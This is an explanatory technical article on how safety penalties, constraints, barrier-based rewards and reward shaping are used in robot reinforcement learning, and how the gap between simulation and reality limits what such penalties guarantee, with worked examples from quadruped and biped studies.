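# Safety penalties in reward functions and the gap between simulation and reality

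## Simulators, rewards and the reality gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In robotics, most of the trials take place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body and surroundings would move. Engineers then copy the finished controller onto a physical machine. The simulator is always somewhat wrong, and the difference between it and the world, together with the resulting loss of performance or safety, is called the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap. Designers commonly subtract points for falls, collisions or overloaded motors to teach the robot caution, but the robot learns that caution under simulated physics that differ from the physics it will face in use.

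### States, actions and returns

A four-legged robot has to walk down a corridor. Its *state* is everything about the robot and the corridor that affects what happens next, including the position and tilt of its body, the angles and speeds of its joints, and the friction between its feet and the floor. The robot takes an *action* many times a second, which here is a target angle for each motor. The *dynamics* are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the current state and action. The robot's sensors measure only part of the state, for example tilt but not friction. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into an action.

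After each action the simulator computes a *reward*, a number whose formula the designer wrote. Suppose it is 1 for a step forward and −5 for a fall. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, with each later reward multiplied by one more power of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three steps forward give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Two steps and then a fall give 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 5 = −2.15. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected return

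$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where π is the policy, r_t the reward at step t, and the expectation an average over whatever is random in the dynamics and the starting position. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the earlier history.

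Only the reward guides this process. If the formula has no term for gearbox wear, training does not favor behavior that reduces it.

### Why robots learn in simulators

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained controllers in simulation to make a small quadruped called Minitaur trot and gallop. One training run took 7 million control steps. At their rate of about six seconds per thousand steps, a run on the robot would have taken nearly twelve hours of uninterrupted walking, and they trained 100 controllers for each comparison. Every fall could also have damaged the robot, and somebody would have had to set it upright. In the simulator, falls were harmless, 25 attempts ran in parallel, and a run finished in three to four and a half hours.

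The same reasoning applies well beyond walking robots. In *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) write that reinforcement learning is confined to simulators because real data are scarce and a bad action can have unbearable consequences. They add that simulation makes learning safe but creates a gap when the policy is used in the real world.

Simulated experience has since become much faster to generate. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes tools that run the physics on graphics processors (Isaac Lab, ManiSkill3, MuJoCo Playground) and a walking study that trained thousands of simulated robots at once. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), credits simulation training with producing quadrupeds that cross rough terrain and drone-racing policies that beat human champions.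 But Gao and colleagues note that throughput does not remove physics errors. In one experiment they cite, a robot that learned to manipulate a cabinet inside an exact digital replica of the real scene succeeded in 100% of simulated trials and 25% of real ones.

### Where the simulator and the world differ

Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that the phrase "reality gap" tends to run together. One is the mismatch between the simulator and the world, in dynamics and in observations. The other is what the mismatch does to a particular policy, which they measure as the difference in expected return:

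$$G(\pi) = \big|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\big|.$$

This second quantity can be small despite a large mismatch if the policy tolerates the errors, so the simulator does not need to be perfect. A small value does not prove that the policy is good, since a policy that makes the robot fall immediately in both simulation and reality has no gap. The return is also an imprecise measure of safety, because a gain in speed can offset the points lost to extra collisions. Da and colleagues define the gap for any metric that can be applied identically in simulation and reality, so one could count collisions instead of using the return.

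The mismatch has many sources, and contact is among the hardest to model. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces in contact may stick, slip or separate. To run fast, simulators approximate this behavior with single contact points, simplified friction laws or small virtual springs. As a result, a grasp that holds an object in simulation can fail in reality because the object slips. These errors matter most in tasks that depend on contact and much less in moving an arm through free space.

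Motors are another source of the gap, as measurements on the Minitaur robot show. In Tan and colleagues' first simulator, motor commands took effect immediately and the sensors reported the result without delay. On the robot, they measured a delay of 3 milliseconds in the loop that drives the motors and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds in the loop that runs the learned policy. Delays of this order can turn a stable correction into an oscillation, because each command responds to a state that has already passed. The simulated motors also behaved differently under load. Real torque levels off as the current rises, so the real robot sank to its feet under controllers that worked in simulation. The first policy, trained without a realistic motor model or any delay, walked slowly in simulation but fell immediately in the laboratory. After the team added both, a galloping policy ran at 1.34 metres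 per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. The learned controllers failed when either correction was left out.

Sensor noise is easy to add to a simulator but hard to make realistic. The usual method draws a new random error at each step from a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how a real depth camera's errors grow with distance, depend on the surface in view and leave gaps along the edges of objects. A policy can average out errors that are independent from one step to the next, but a persistent error looks to the policy like a real feature of the world.

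Simulators also leave things out. Simulated rooms are tidy and their objects have simplified outlines, so a robot may hit a protruding part that was missing from its training world. People are harder to simulate than objects. Simulators usually represent them as figures with preset movements and a few basic reactions, and a policy can come to rely on courtesy that real pedestrians do not show. To prepare a table-tennis robot to rally with non-professional players, *i-Sim2Real* (2022) first fitted a coarse model of human behaviour to real data, then trained the robot against that model in simulation.

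Safety measures can add to the mismatch between simulation and reality. Laboratories often use software limits called virtual walls to keep a real robot out of part of the room, but leave them out of the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that the policy then encounters interventions it never learned to respond to.

### Domain randomization

The standard remedy is to train in many slightly different simulators at once. In *domain randomization* the training program draws the physical parameters at random, typically at the start of each episode, and the policy has to do well across the draws. If ξ stands for the parameters and p for the distribution that the designer chose, training maximises

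$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big].$$

Researchers hope that real-world values will fall inside the range. For Minitaur, Tan and colleagues varied the mass between 80% and 120% of the measured value, the delay between 0 and 40 milliseconds, and the friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, the usual range for rubber feet on carpet. They then ran the policies on the robot without further training, a practice known as *zero-shot transfer*.

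Across a range of simulated test conditions, controllers trained with randomization varied less in their returns than controllers trained on a single setting, but their average return was lower. On the robot, randomization narrowed the gap between simulation and reality. The best results came from combining it with a policy that received only four measurements of tilt and rotation, and the robot then stayed upright to the end of all nine test runs. Randomization did not make up for inaccurate physics, since random pushes during training still left a large gap when the simulator lacked the motor model and the delays.

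That failure points to a general limit of randomization, which varies numbers inside a physics engine but leaves its structure fixed. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), that structure, such as the assumption that bodies in contact are rigid, may not match reality. For example, changing the friction coefficient cannot make a rigid gripper pad soft. The same survey cites a proof that transfer can succeed without real-world samples if the randomized range covers reality well enough. But as far as the cart-balancing study *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) could establish, the known bounds on the gap require a finite set of possible actions, and motor commands vary continuously.

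The formula is an average, so a dangerously slippery floor counts only in proportion to how often the draw produces one.

When engineers can measure the real system, they can also correct the simulator directly. Gao and colleagues describe a study of humanoid hands that used less than four minutes of real motion data to pick the best-matching simulated robot. Eight of ten grasping policies trained on that model worked on the real hand, while none trained on the worst-matching model did. Varying the training scenes also helps. In the cabinet experiment, stronger randomization raised real-world success from 25% to 55%, and training on similar but not identical cabinets raised it to 90%.

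### A price or a limit

None of these techniques specifies what the robot must avoid. Designers most often do that through *reward shaping*, which means adding terms to a task's reward to change what the policy learns or how fast it learns. One family of additions, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged and can only affect the speed of learning. A *safety penalty*, by contrast, is meant to change which policy is best. It is a negative term for unsafe states or actions, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses.

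Minitaur's reward has the same form, but it penalizes energy use rather than danger. At each step it equals the distance covered in the desired direction minus w times the energy used, with w = 0.008 throughout. The reward has no term for falls, but the episode ends when the body tilts by more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), so a robot that falls loses any reward it would have received afterwards.

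The alternative is to keep separate books. The simulator records a *cost* c_t alongside the reward, for instance 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a *budget* d, the most cost that a policy may accumulate in expectation. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

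Many algorithms for solving it still use a penalty weight internally, but they adjust the weight during training until the cost meets the budget.

A made-up example shows the difference between penalising falls and limiting them. Suppose the robot can learn two gaits, with no discounting of rewards. The fast gait earns 10 points per episode and ends in a fall 20% of the time; the careful gait earns 7 and falls 2% of the time. With a penalty of 10 per fall, the fast gait scores 10 − 2 = 8 and the careful one 7 − 0.2 = 6.8, so training favours the fast gait. With a penalty of 20, the scores are 6 and 6.6, so training favours the careful gait. But if the fast gait's reward then rises to 20 points and everything else stays the same, it scores 16 to the careful gait's 6.6, and the robot goes back to falling in 20% of episodes. A budget of 0.05 falls per episode would rule out the fast gait however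 many points it earned.

A penalty, then, trades safety against reward at a fixed rate, so enough reward can outweigh any number of falls. A constraint limits falls however much reward they would bring. But it applies only on average, so an agent that falls once in every twenty episodes still satisfies it. Discounting loosens the limit further: with γ = 0.99, a fall at the hundredth step counts as only 0.37 of a fall.

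The penalty and the constraint both rely on numbers from the simulator. The careful gait's 2% fall rate is simulated, and if the real corridor is more slippery, the true rate might be 15%, three times the budget, even though the policy satisfied the constraint in training. Raising the penalty until the careful gait scores higher gives no better assurance, since the designer would be tuning it against the same simulated falls. The safety signal may also have no real counterpart. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated rewards can use exact knowledge of every collision, which a physical robot does not have. In zero-shot transfer, only the policy, a fixed network that maps observations to actions, goes onto the robot, without the penalty or the cost record. This leaves open how much of the safety learned in training carries over when the simulator is wrong.

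## How safety penalties are used to prepare simulated policies for reality

The reward for a walking robot typically adds up a dozen or more terms, most of them penalties, with weights that the designer has tuned by trial and error. Some penalties protect the hardware. Others discourage movements that the simulator reproduces badly, so the policy is more likely to work on the real robot.

### One robot's reward, term by term

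In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a policy to make the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with twelve motors, follow commanded speeds. The policy sets a target angle for each joint fifty times a second. At every step the simulator adds up five positive terms and fourteen penalties.

Two of the positive terms measure the task itself. For forward and sideways speed the robot earns

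$$5\,e^{-|v_{\text{commanded}} - v_{\text{actual}}|},$$

which is 5 points at exactly the right speed and about 3 when the speed is off by half a metre per second. A similar term, also with weight 5, covers the turning rate. The remaining three reward a regular gait (weight 10), time with the feet in the air (5) and lifting the feet clear of the ground (5). The penalties are these:

| What the penalty measures | Weight |
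|---|---|
| Motor torque | −0.0005 |
| Joint speed | −0.015 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.0002 |
| Change in the action since the previous step | −1.5 |
| Distance of the joints from the normal standing posture | −0.75 |
| Force on the feet, squared | −0.00002 |
| Sliding of a foot that is on the ground | −1 |
| Uneven air time between the feet | −1 |
| Tilt of the trunk | −5 |
| Rolling and pitching speed of the trunk | −2 |
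| Calf touching something | −1 |
| Thigh touching something | −10 |
| Joint at or past its speed limit | −10 |
| Joint at or past its angle limit | −100 |

The weights differ so much partly because the quantities have different units. Despite the tiny weight on foot force, a foot that lands with a force of 200 newtons brings a penalty of 0.8 points. At 400 newtons the penalty is 3.2 points, because the formula squares the force. The penalty for exceeding a joint's angle limit is severe, even allowing for units. The robot loses 100 points if one joint is past its limit for one time step, as much as it gains from 0.4 seconds at perfect speed. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz chose this weight after earlier policies had hit the joint limits for a single time step.

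The table has no separate entry for falls. A robot lying on its side receives the tilt penalty at every step, probably along with some contact penalties, and gets little reward for speed. By contrast, Minitaur's training episodes ended when the robot fell, and some reward functions also apply a one-time penalty when that happens.

### Protecting the machine or staying where the simulator is accurate

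Dowdy and Chagas Vaz added the joint-limit terms for safety and the foot-force term to soften contact and lower the risk of hardware damage. They added the contact terms because the robot's calves had scraped the ground when it walked backwards in earlier attempts. They also weighted smooth actions and normal posture more heavily than other designers do because this improved the robot's performance at high speed.

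Similar terms can also be used to help a policy transfer from simulation to reality. In *Dynamic Bipedal Maneuvers through Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Batke and colleagues (2022) taught the two-legged robot Cassie to make a 90-degree turn in four steps while running. Their reward includes terms for smooth actions, low torque, low speed in some hip motors and keeping the legs from hitting each other. They say the whole group is meant to make this transfer successful.

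The motor and delay errors found on Minitaur suggest why this might work. A simple motor model is most accurate at moderate torque, and a delayed command does less harm when it is close to the previous one. A torque penalty can therefore protect the gearbox and also keep the policy in the range where the simulator is accurate. But it keeps the policy in that range only indirectly, because its formula has no term for the simulator's error.

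Researchers seldom change these terms alone, so it is hard to tell how much they contribute. Yu and colleagues compared four versions of their reward, but all four contained the control terms, at 19 to 27% of the total weight. They also randomized friction, mass and joint damping, pushed the simulated robot with forces of up to 40 newtons, and built the real robot's state estimator into the simulator. Cassie's successful turn on artificial turf resulted from all of these measures combined.

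The Go1 policy also transferred zero-shot. The robot reached 2.0 metres per second, tracked commanded speeds about as well as it did under the manufacturer's controller, and stumbled but did not fall when the experimenters kicked it three times. Two observations hint at causes other than the reward. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz recorded joint data from the robot and trained a small neural network to predict the torque its motors would produce. Before they added this network to the simulator, they met "significant challenges with the sim-to-real gap". They also saw steadier walking on the robot when they ran the policy at 100 steps a second instead of the 50 used in training. Their hardware tests measured speed tracking and recovery from kicks, not how often a joint passed its limit.

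The Minitaur experiments separate the effect of the penalty from that of the simulator more cleanly, because Tan and colleagues kept the energy penalty the same while they corrected the simulator. The penalty could not make up for an inaccurate simulator. With an accurate one, the learned gaits were energy-efficient in reality too. The real robot used 189 watts to gallop, compared with 290 for a hand-designed gallop of about the same speed, and 72 watts to trot, compared with 93 for a hand-designed trot. These results are consistent with the purpose of the energy penalty, but Tan and colleagues did not train a version without it for comparison.

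### Penalties that grow near a limit

The Go1's angle-limit penalty is zero until a joint reaches its limit, so it gives the policy no signal as the joint approaches. *CBF-RL* (2025) sorts earlier safety penalties into those of fixed size, those proportional to a correction of the action, and those inspired by *barrier functions*. Penalties of the last type change the reward before the limit is reached.

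A barrier function h is positive while the robot is inside its safe range, zero at the edge and negative outside. Control theorists use it to prove safety. If a robot starts inside the range and at every moment

$$\dot h + \kappa h \ge 0,$$

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and κ is a positive constant, it never leaves. The condition lets h shrink, but ever more slowly as h approaches zero, so the robot has to brake on its way to the edge. Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, turn the left-hand side of this condition into a reward:

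$$r' = r + \dot h + \kappa h.$$

For a joint whose angle s should stay between s_min and s_max, one of their two choices is

$$h(s) = \delta\,(s_{\max} - s)(s - s_{\min}),$$

with δ a positive weight. Suppose the limits are −1 and 1 and both constants equal 1. The added reward is then 1 − s² − 2sṡ, where ṡ is the joint's speed. At rest at an angle of 0.8, the joint earns 0.36. If it is moving outward at 0.5 it loses 0.44 instead, although it has broken no limit, and if it is moving back at the same speed it earns 1.16. A penalty on the angle alone would treat all three cases alike. Nilaksh and colleagues argue that separate limits on angle and speed can also keep a robot within bounds while it fails at its task, because the speed that is safe depends on the distance left.

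Without discounting, the ḣ terms in the added reward sum over an episode to the last h minus the first, because the intermediate values cancel. This makes them close to potential-based shaping. The κh term does not cancel, and it is the main reason the best policy keeps away from the limits.

The formula no longer guarantees safety once it becomes part of the reward. In control theory the inequality must hold at every moment, but a learning robot may accept a negative score in exchange for more speed. Nilaksh and colleagues write that their method gives no safety guarantee and does not make training safe. They chose the weights by trying a grid of values. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that such weights are brittle, since the robot still breaks its limits if they are too small and becomes overly cautious if they are too large. The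 review adds that violations can occur when conditions differ from those in training, as they do when a policy leaves the simulator.

Nilaksh and colleagues measured gains in efficiency more than in safety. On a simulated humanoid, the policy trained with an exponential barrier, which is nearly flat inside the limits and drops steeply outside, needed about 49% of the energy that the ordinary policy used for the same kinetic energy, and it learned 1.56 times faster. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the quadratic barrier cut energy use to 59%. They then trained policies for the Go1, taking angle limits from the robot's specifications and randomly varying mass, motor strength, friction and gravity during training. They report better control on the real robot, and in a sample run of the speed-tracking task, the commands to two shoulder joints were smaller and smoother than under the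 ordinary reward. Such commands may be easier on the motors, but they don't show how often the robot broke its limits.

A second version of the idea has produced more spectacular machines. Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, use a logarithm, which falls ever more steeply as the margin z to a limit shrinks. An ordinary logarithm is useless once the robot passes the limit, because it has no value for negative z. They therefore switch to a quadratic curve at a small distance δ before the edge:

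$$B(z;\delta) = \begin{cases} \log z, & z > \delta,\\[2pt] \log\delta - \tfrac12\Big[\big(\tfrac{z-2\delta}{\delta}\big)^2 - 1\Big], & z \le \delta. \end{cases}$$

The reward adds one such term for the upper limit and one for the lower, each multiplied by 0.1. For joint speed on a four-legged robot, the limits are ±8 radians per second and δ is 2. A joint then scores 0.42 at rest, 0.33 at 6 radians per second and 0.20 at the limit. Beyond the limit, the score drops quickly, to −0.38 at 12 and −1.36 at 16, but it stays finite and always rises towards the permitted range, so the policy can learn from violations.

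Sharp penalties can make training favour a policy that ends the episode early, if an awkward posture is penalised more per step than ending the episode. Kim and colleagues subtract points when any body part other than the calves and feet touches the surroundings, which also ends the episode. To stop the sharp penalties from outweighing this contact penalty, they use separate networks to estimate future barrier rewards and future ordinary rewards, and put the two on a common scale before combining them.

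The 45-kilogram robot HOUND galloped at 4.67 metres per second, climbed obstacles of up to 58 centimetres and ran on two legs at 3.6 metres per second, all without cameras or other sensors to detect its surroundings. In simulation, halving or doubling δ made no noticeable difference to how well the robot tracked its commanded speed, so this parameter at least needs little tuning. Kim and colleagues designed the method to guide the style of movement rather than to enforce limits strictly. HOUND's results are evidence that barrier rewards can produce policies that work on hardware, but they don't establish how reliably such a policy stays within a limit that matters.

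### Rewards written by language models

Choosing all these weights takes time. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model GPT-4 to do it. It builds on an earlier system, Eureka, in which a language model writes several reward functions as code. Eureka trains a policy on each, returns the scores to the language model and prompts it for improved versions. It keeps the reward function that produces the best task score in the simulator.

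That selection rule is a problem for transfer because a simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore favours rewards without a torque penalty. Adding one afterwards is difficult, because a penalty that is too large relative to the other terms makes the robot overcautious. DrEureka instead adds a safety instruction to the language model's task description, asking for terms that reward stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the movement. It still chooses between candidate rewards by task performance.

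DrEureka also lets the language model choose the ranges for domain randomization. To guide it, the system first runs the trained policy in altered simulators, changing one physical parameter at a time, and notes the values at which the policy still works. The language model then picks ranges within those bounds. Ma and colleagues tested the resulting policies on a real Go1, which had to run along a five-metre track at a commanded 2 metres per second:

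| Reward and randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka: no safety instruction, no randomization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka reward, no randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka reward, ranges chosen without guidance | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Full DrEureka, average of 16 choices of ranges | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Full DrEureka, best choice | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Reward and ranges designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

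The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the safety instruction. Both policies were trained without randomization. The robot did not walk without the instruction but reached 1.21 metres per second with it. This is among the best evidence that penalties can help a policy transfer from simulation to reality, though the comparison is not fully controlled, since two searches by a language model may produce rewards that differ in more than their safety terms. Well-chosen randomization then added 0.45 metres per second on average.

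The third row is more worrying. These policies had the same safety-minded reward, but the language model had chosen the ranges without knowing which values were feasible. Of the 16 policies, 15 moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the robot's motors. The best run in the table used the same penalties, so their effect depended on the simulated worlds in which the policy learned.

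The method had mixed results on other tasks. When a robot hand had to turn a cube for 20 seconds, the best DrEureka policy rotated it 9.4 radians, compared with 3.2 for the human-designed policy. The average DrEureka policy also turned the cube further than the human-designed one, but dropped it after 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20. In a harder test, the Go1 balanced on a yoga ball, which the simulator could not model accurately. It stayed up for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a strap to catch it, and for more than four minutes outdoors.

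Later work has tried to make machine-written rewards easier to inspect. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, ask a language model for statements in a formal logic about time, without numbers, such as "throughout the last H steps, every motor stayed below its maximum torque". They estimate most of the missing thresholds from recordings of expert controllers and discard any statement that the experts violate more than half the time. For the torque rule, the robot (Google's Barkour) has a known limit of 18 newton-metres, and the safety signal is the smallest margin that any motor had at any moment in the window:

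$$\rho = \min_{k,\,j}\big(18 - |\tau_j(k)|\big),$$

where τ_j(k) is the torque of motor j at step k. A single spike to 20 newton-metres makes this −2 however gentle the other steps were, while an average would hide it. The final reward still adds the combined safety score to scores for speed tracking and gait, each with a weight, so it remains a price and not a limit.

In simulation, the results depended on whether the designers prescribed a gait for each speed. When they did, statements written by the model Qwen 3.6 led to a policy that survived every run at speeds up to 2.1 metres per second, while a policy trained on reward code written directly by GPT-5.5 survived none at 1.9 or above. Without prescribed gaits, the Qwen policy failed at 1.6 metres per second and above, and the policy trained on direct code succeeded at every speed. Some policies with perfect scores still bounced hard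 at a slow walking pace. Someone has to watch the robot to notice such a fault, though an inspectable reward makes the fault easier to trace.

### Correcting the reward with real data

The penalties so far contain no measurement of the gap itself. In 2020 Eysenbach and colleagues proposed *off-dynamics reinforcement learning*, which estimates where simulated and real dynamics differ and adjusts the reward accordingly. When the simulator moves from state s to state s′ after action a, the robot receives an extra

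$$\Delta r = \log \frac{p_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s, a)}{p_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s, a)},$$

the logarithm of how much more likely that step is in reality than in the simulator. Imagine a sharp turn in which the robot's foot holds 90% of the time in simulation but only 30% in reality. When the foot holds, the correction is log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10. When it slips, the correction is log(0.7/0.1), or +1.95. Over many simulated turns the average is −0.79, so the policy learns to avoid turns that work mainly in the simulator.

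That average is never positive, because it is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The correction therefore penalises any disagreement between simulation and reality, even when reality is safer. If the foot held 30% of the time in simulation and 90% in reality, the average would be −1.03 and the policy would avoid a turn that is in fact safe. A designer who cares about falls still needs a separate penalty for them.

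The real transition probabilities are unknown, but the method needs only their ratio to the simulated ones. It trains two classifiers to predict whether data came from the simulator or the robot. One uses the state, the action and the next state, and the other uses only the state and action. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds from the first minus the log-odds from the second equal Δr. The method requires recorded steps from the real robot, but not real rewards or equations for its physics. The recordings have to cover the manoeuvres in question, which is difficult when those are dangerous. If the robot has never tried a sharp turn, the classifiers can only extrapolate. Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method between pairs of simulated environments, with one standing in for reality, which is easier than recording falls on a real robot.

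*Simulation-guided fine-tuning*, which Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues introduced in 2025, moves the learning itself onto the robot. It starts from the *value function* learned in simulation, an estimate V_sim(s) of the return the robot can still expect from state s. The method uses this estimate as the potential in potential-based shaping. In the notation of Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, with V_sim as the potential, the shaped reward is

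$$r' = r + \gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s).$$

If V_sim were exactly right for the real world, the best action would score zero on average and every worse action would score below zero. The robot could then judge an action by its immediate result instead of waiting for the episode to end, so it would need much less real experience. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes an earlier experiment that set the discount factor to zero when learning directly on hardware, so that only the immediate shaped reward counted. The experiment's main case study was balancing a pole on a cart, using a value function from simulation.

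Because V_sim comes from a simulator, it is wrong in places. If the robot learns over full episodes, the potentials cancel and these errors do not change which policy is best. With a short horizon, the robot learns faster, but the potentials do not cancel and some of the simulator's errors affect what it learns. For example, a state from which the simulated robot always recovered has a high V_sim, even if the real robot falls from it. The safety penalties do not lower V_sim for that state because the simulated robot never incurred them there.

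Fine-tuning needs real actions, their results and a real reward, so the robot must be able to detect the falls or collisions that the designer wants to penalise. It must also withstand them without breaking, which is not a concern in simulation.

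## What a reward term can and cannot say about safety

The potentials in simulation-guided fine-tuning cancel over a full episode, so they don't change the best policy. This follows from a 1999 theorem, which also implies that such terms cannot make a robot more careful. A safety penalty has to change the best policy. Whether it does so in the right way depends on the dynamics, and in some problems no penalty weight produces the policy the designer wants.

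### Shaping that cancels out

Rewarding an agent for progress can teach it to circle instead of reaching its goal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the rider gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it scores more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a more realistic simulated bicycle. They rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

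Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to the form of the added term and found a form that avoids them. For a step from s to s′ it is the term already used in simulation-guided fine-tuning, with any potential Φ in place of the simulator's value function:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of N steps these additions sum to

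$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. As N grows, γ^N shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of policies and the gaps between them. On the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal adds 3 points for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back. A step forward and a step back together still lose 2 points, as they did before the designer added the potential.

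This calculation doesn't involve the transition probabilities, so the best policy stays the best under any dynamics, whether in the simulator or on the robot, though the two may already have different best policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* extend the result to potentials that change between time steps.

As in fine-tuning, the benefit is earlier feedback. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crosses a grid, loses 1 point per move, and goes in its intended direction 80% of the time. Dividing a square's distance from the goal by 0.8 gives roughly the number of moves left, and the square's potential is the negative of that number. The agent can then tell from a single move whether it has made progress.

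The same cancellation prevents designers from adding safety this way. Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep away from a staircase and gives the floor beside the stairs a potential of −10, with 0 everywhere else and γ = 0.9. The robot loses 9 points when it moves onto that floor, gains 1 if it waits there for one time step, and gains 10 when it moves back. Discounted to the start, these add up to −9 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 0. If the robot falls down the stairs instead of moving back, it gains the same 10 points, because it also moves to a state with potential 0. The learner may avoid the stairs early in training, but the best policy is no safer than before.

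Giving the fallen state itself a potential of −100 makes the robot lose 90 points when it falls. If the simulation continues with the robot on the floor, the shaping term adds 10 points at every later step, and their discounted sum is exactly 90. If the simulator stops at the fall, the robot never gets those points back, and the term acts as an ordinary fall penalty. The theorem does not cover that case, because it requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode can end.

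*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other addition can make a worse policy come out best in some problem, unless the designer knows more about that problem. A safety penalty is such an addition, and its effect depends on the dynamics. Suppose a shortcut earns 2 extra points and a fall brings a penalty of 20. The shortcut gives a higher average reward if the robot falls there less than 10% of the time. With a simulated fall rate of 5%, training favours the shortcut. If the real rate is 30%, each attempt scores 4 points less on average than the long way round.

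### How large a penalty prevents failure

A designer who wants no failures might make the penalty very large. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out when this succeeds and how large the penalty has to be.

They start by observing that a robot's failure can become unavoidable before it happens. In one of their examples, a robot driving along a shelf rolls over the edge. It has not yet hit the ground, but no command to its wheels can prevent the impact. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the robot can still avoid failure forever. From any state in the kernel, some action keeps the robot inside it. Once the robot leaves, it fails within a finite time whatever it does.

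The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, that failure ends the episode, and that failure occurs at most some fixed time T after leaving the kernel. Under these conditions, there is a finite threshold p\* such that, for any larger penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the kernel and earns as much as any safe policy can.

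The proof compares the best that could happen after leaving the kernel with the worst that could happen after staying. A robot that leaves can collect rewards for at most T + 1 steps before the penalty arrives, so its return from then on is at most

$$R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{T} p.$$

The penalty has to be large enough for even this to be worse than the least attractive way of staying inside:

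$$R_{QU} + \gamma\Big[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{T}p\Big] \;<\; R_{QV} + \gamma \inf V.$$

Solving for p gives the threshold

$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{QU}-R_{QV}}{\gamma} - \inf V\right].$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| γ | Discount factor |
| T | Longest time to failure, in steps, once failure is unavoidable |
| R_U | Largest one-step reward in any state outside the kernel |
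| R_QU | Largest reward for an action that takes the robot out of the kernel or leaves it outside |
| R_QV | Smallest reward for an action that keeps the robot in the kernel |
| inf V | Lowest value in the kernel, where a state's value is the best return from there without ever failing |

Take a task in which a reckless move earns 1 point per step and a safe one may earn nothing, so that R_U = R_QU = 1, R_QV = 0 and inf V = 0. The threshold then depends on T and the discount factor:

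| Longest time to failure | p\* with γ = 0.9 | p\* with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 20 steps | 82 | 24 |
| 50 steps | 2,147 | 68 |

The Go1 takes fifty actions a second, so 20 steps last 0.4 seconds and 50 steps last one second, a plausible range for a stumble that ends in a fall. The threshold rises so steeply because discounting shrinks the penalty with every step between it and the decision that caused it. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 82 that arrives 20 steps later counts for only about 10.

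Massiani and colleagues conclude that it is better to penalise an early sign of unavoidable failure than a late one. Ending Minitaur's episodes when its body tilts 29 degrees, before it hits the floor, likewise makes the loss of reward follow the mistake sooner.
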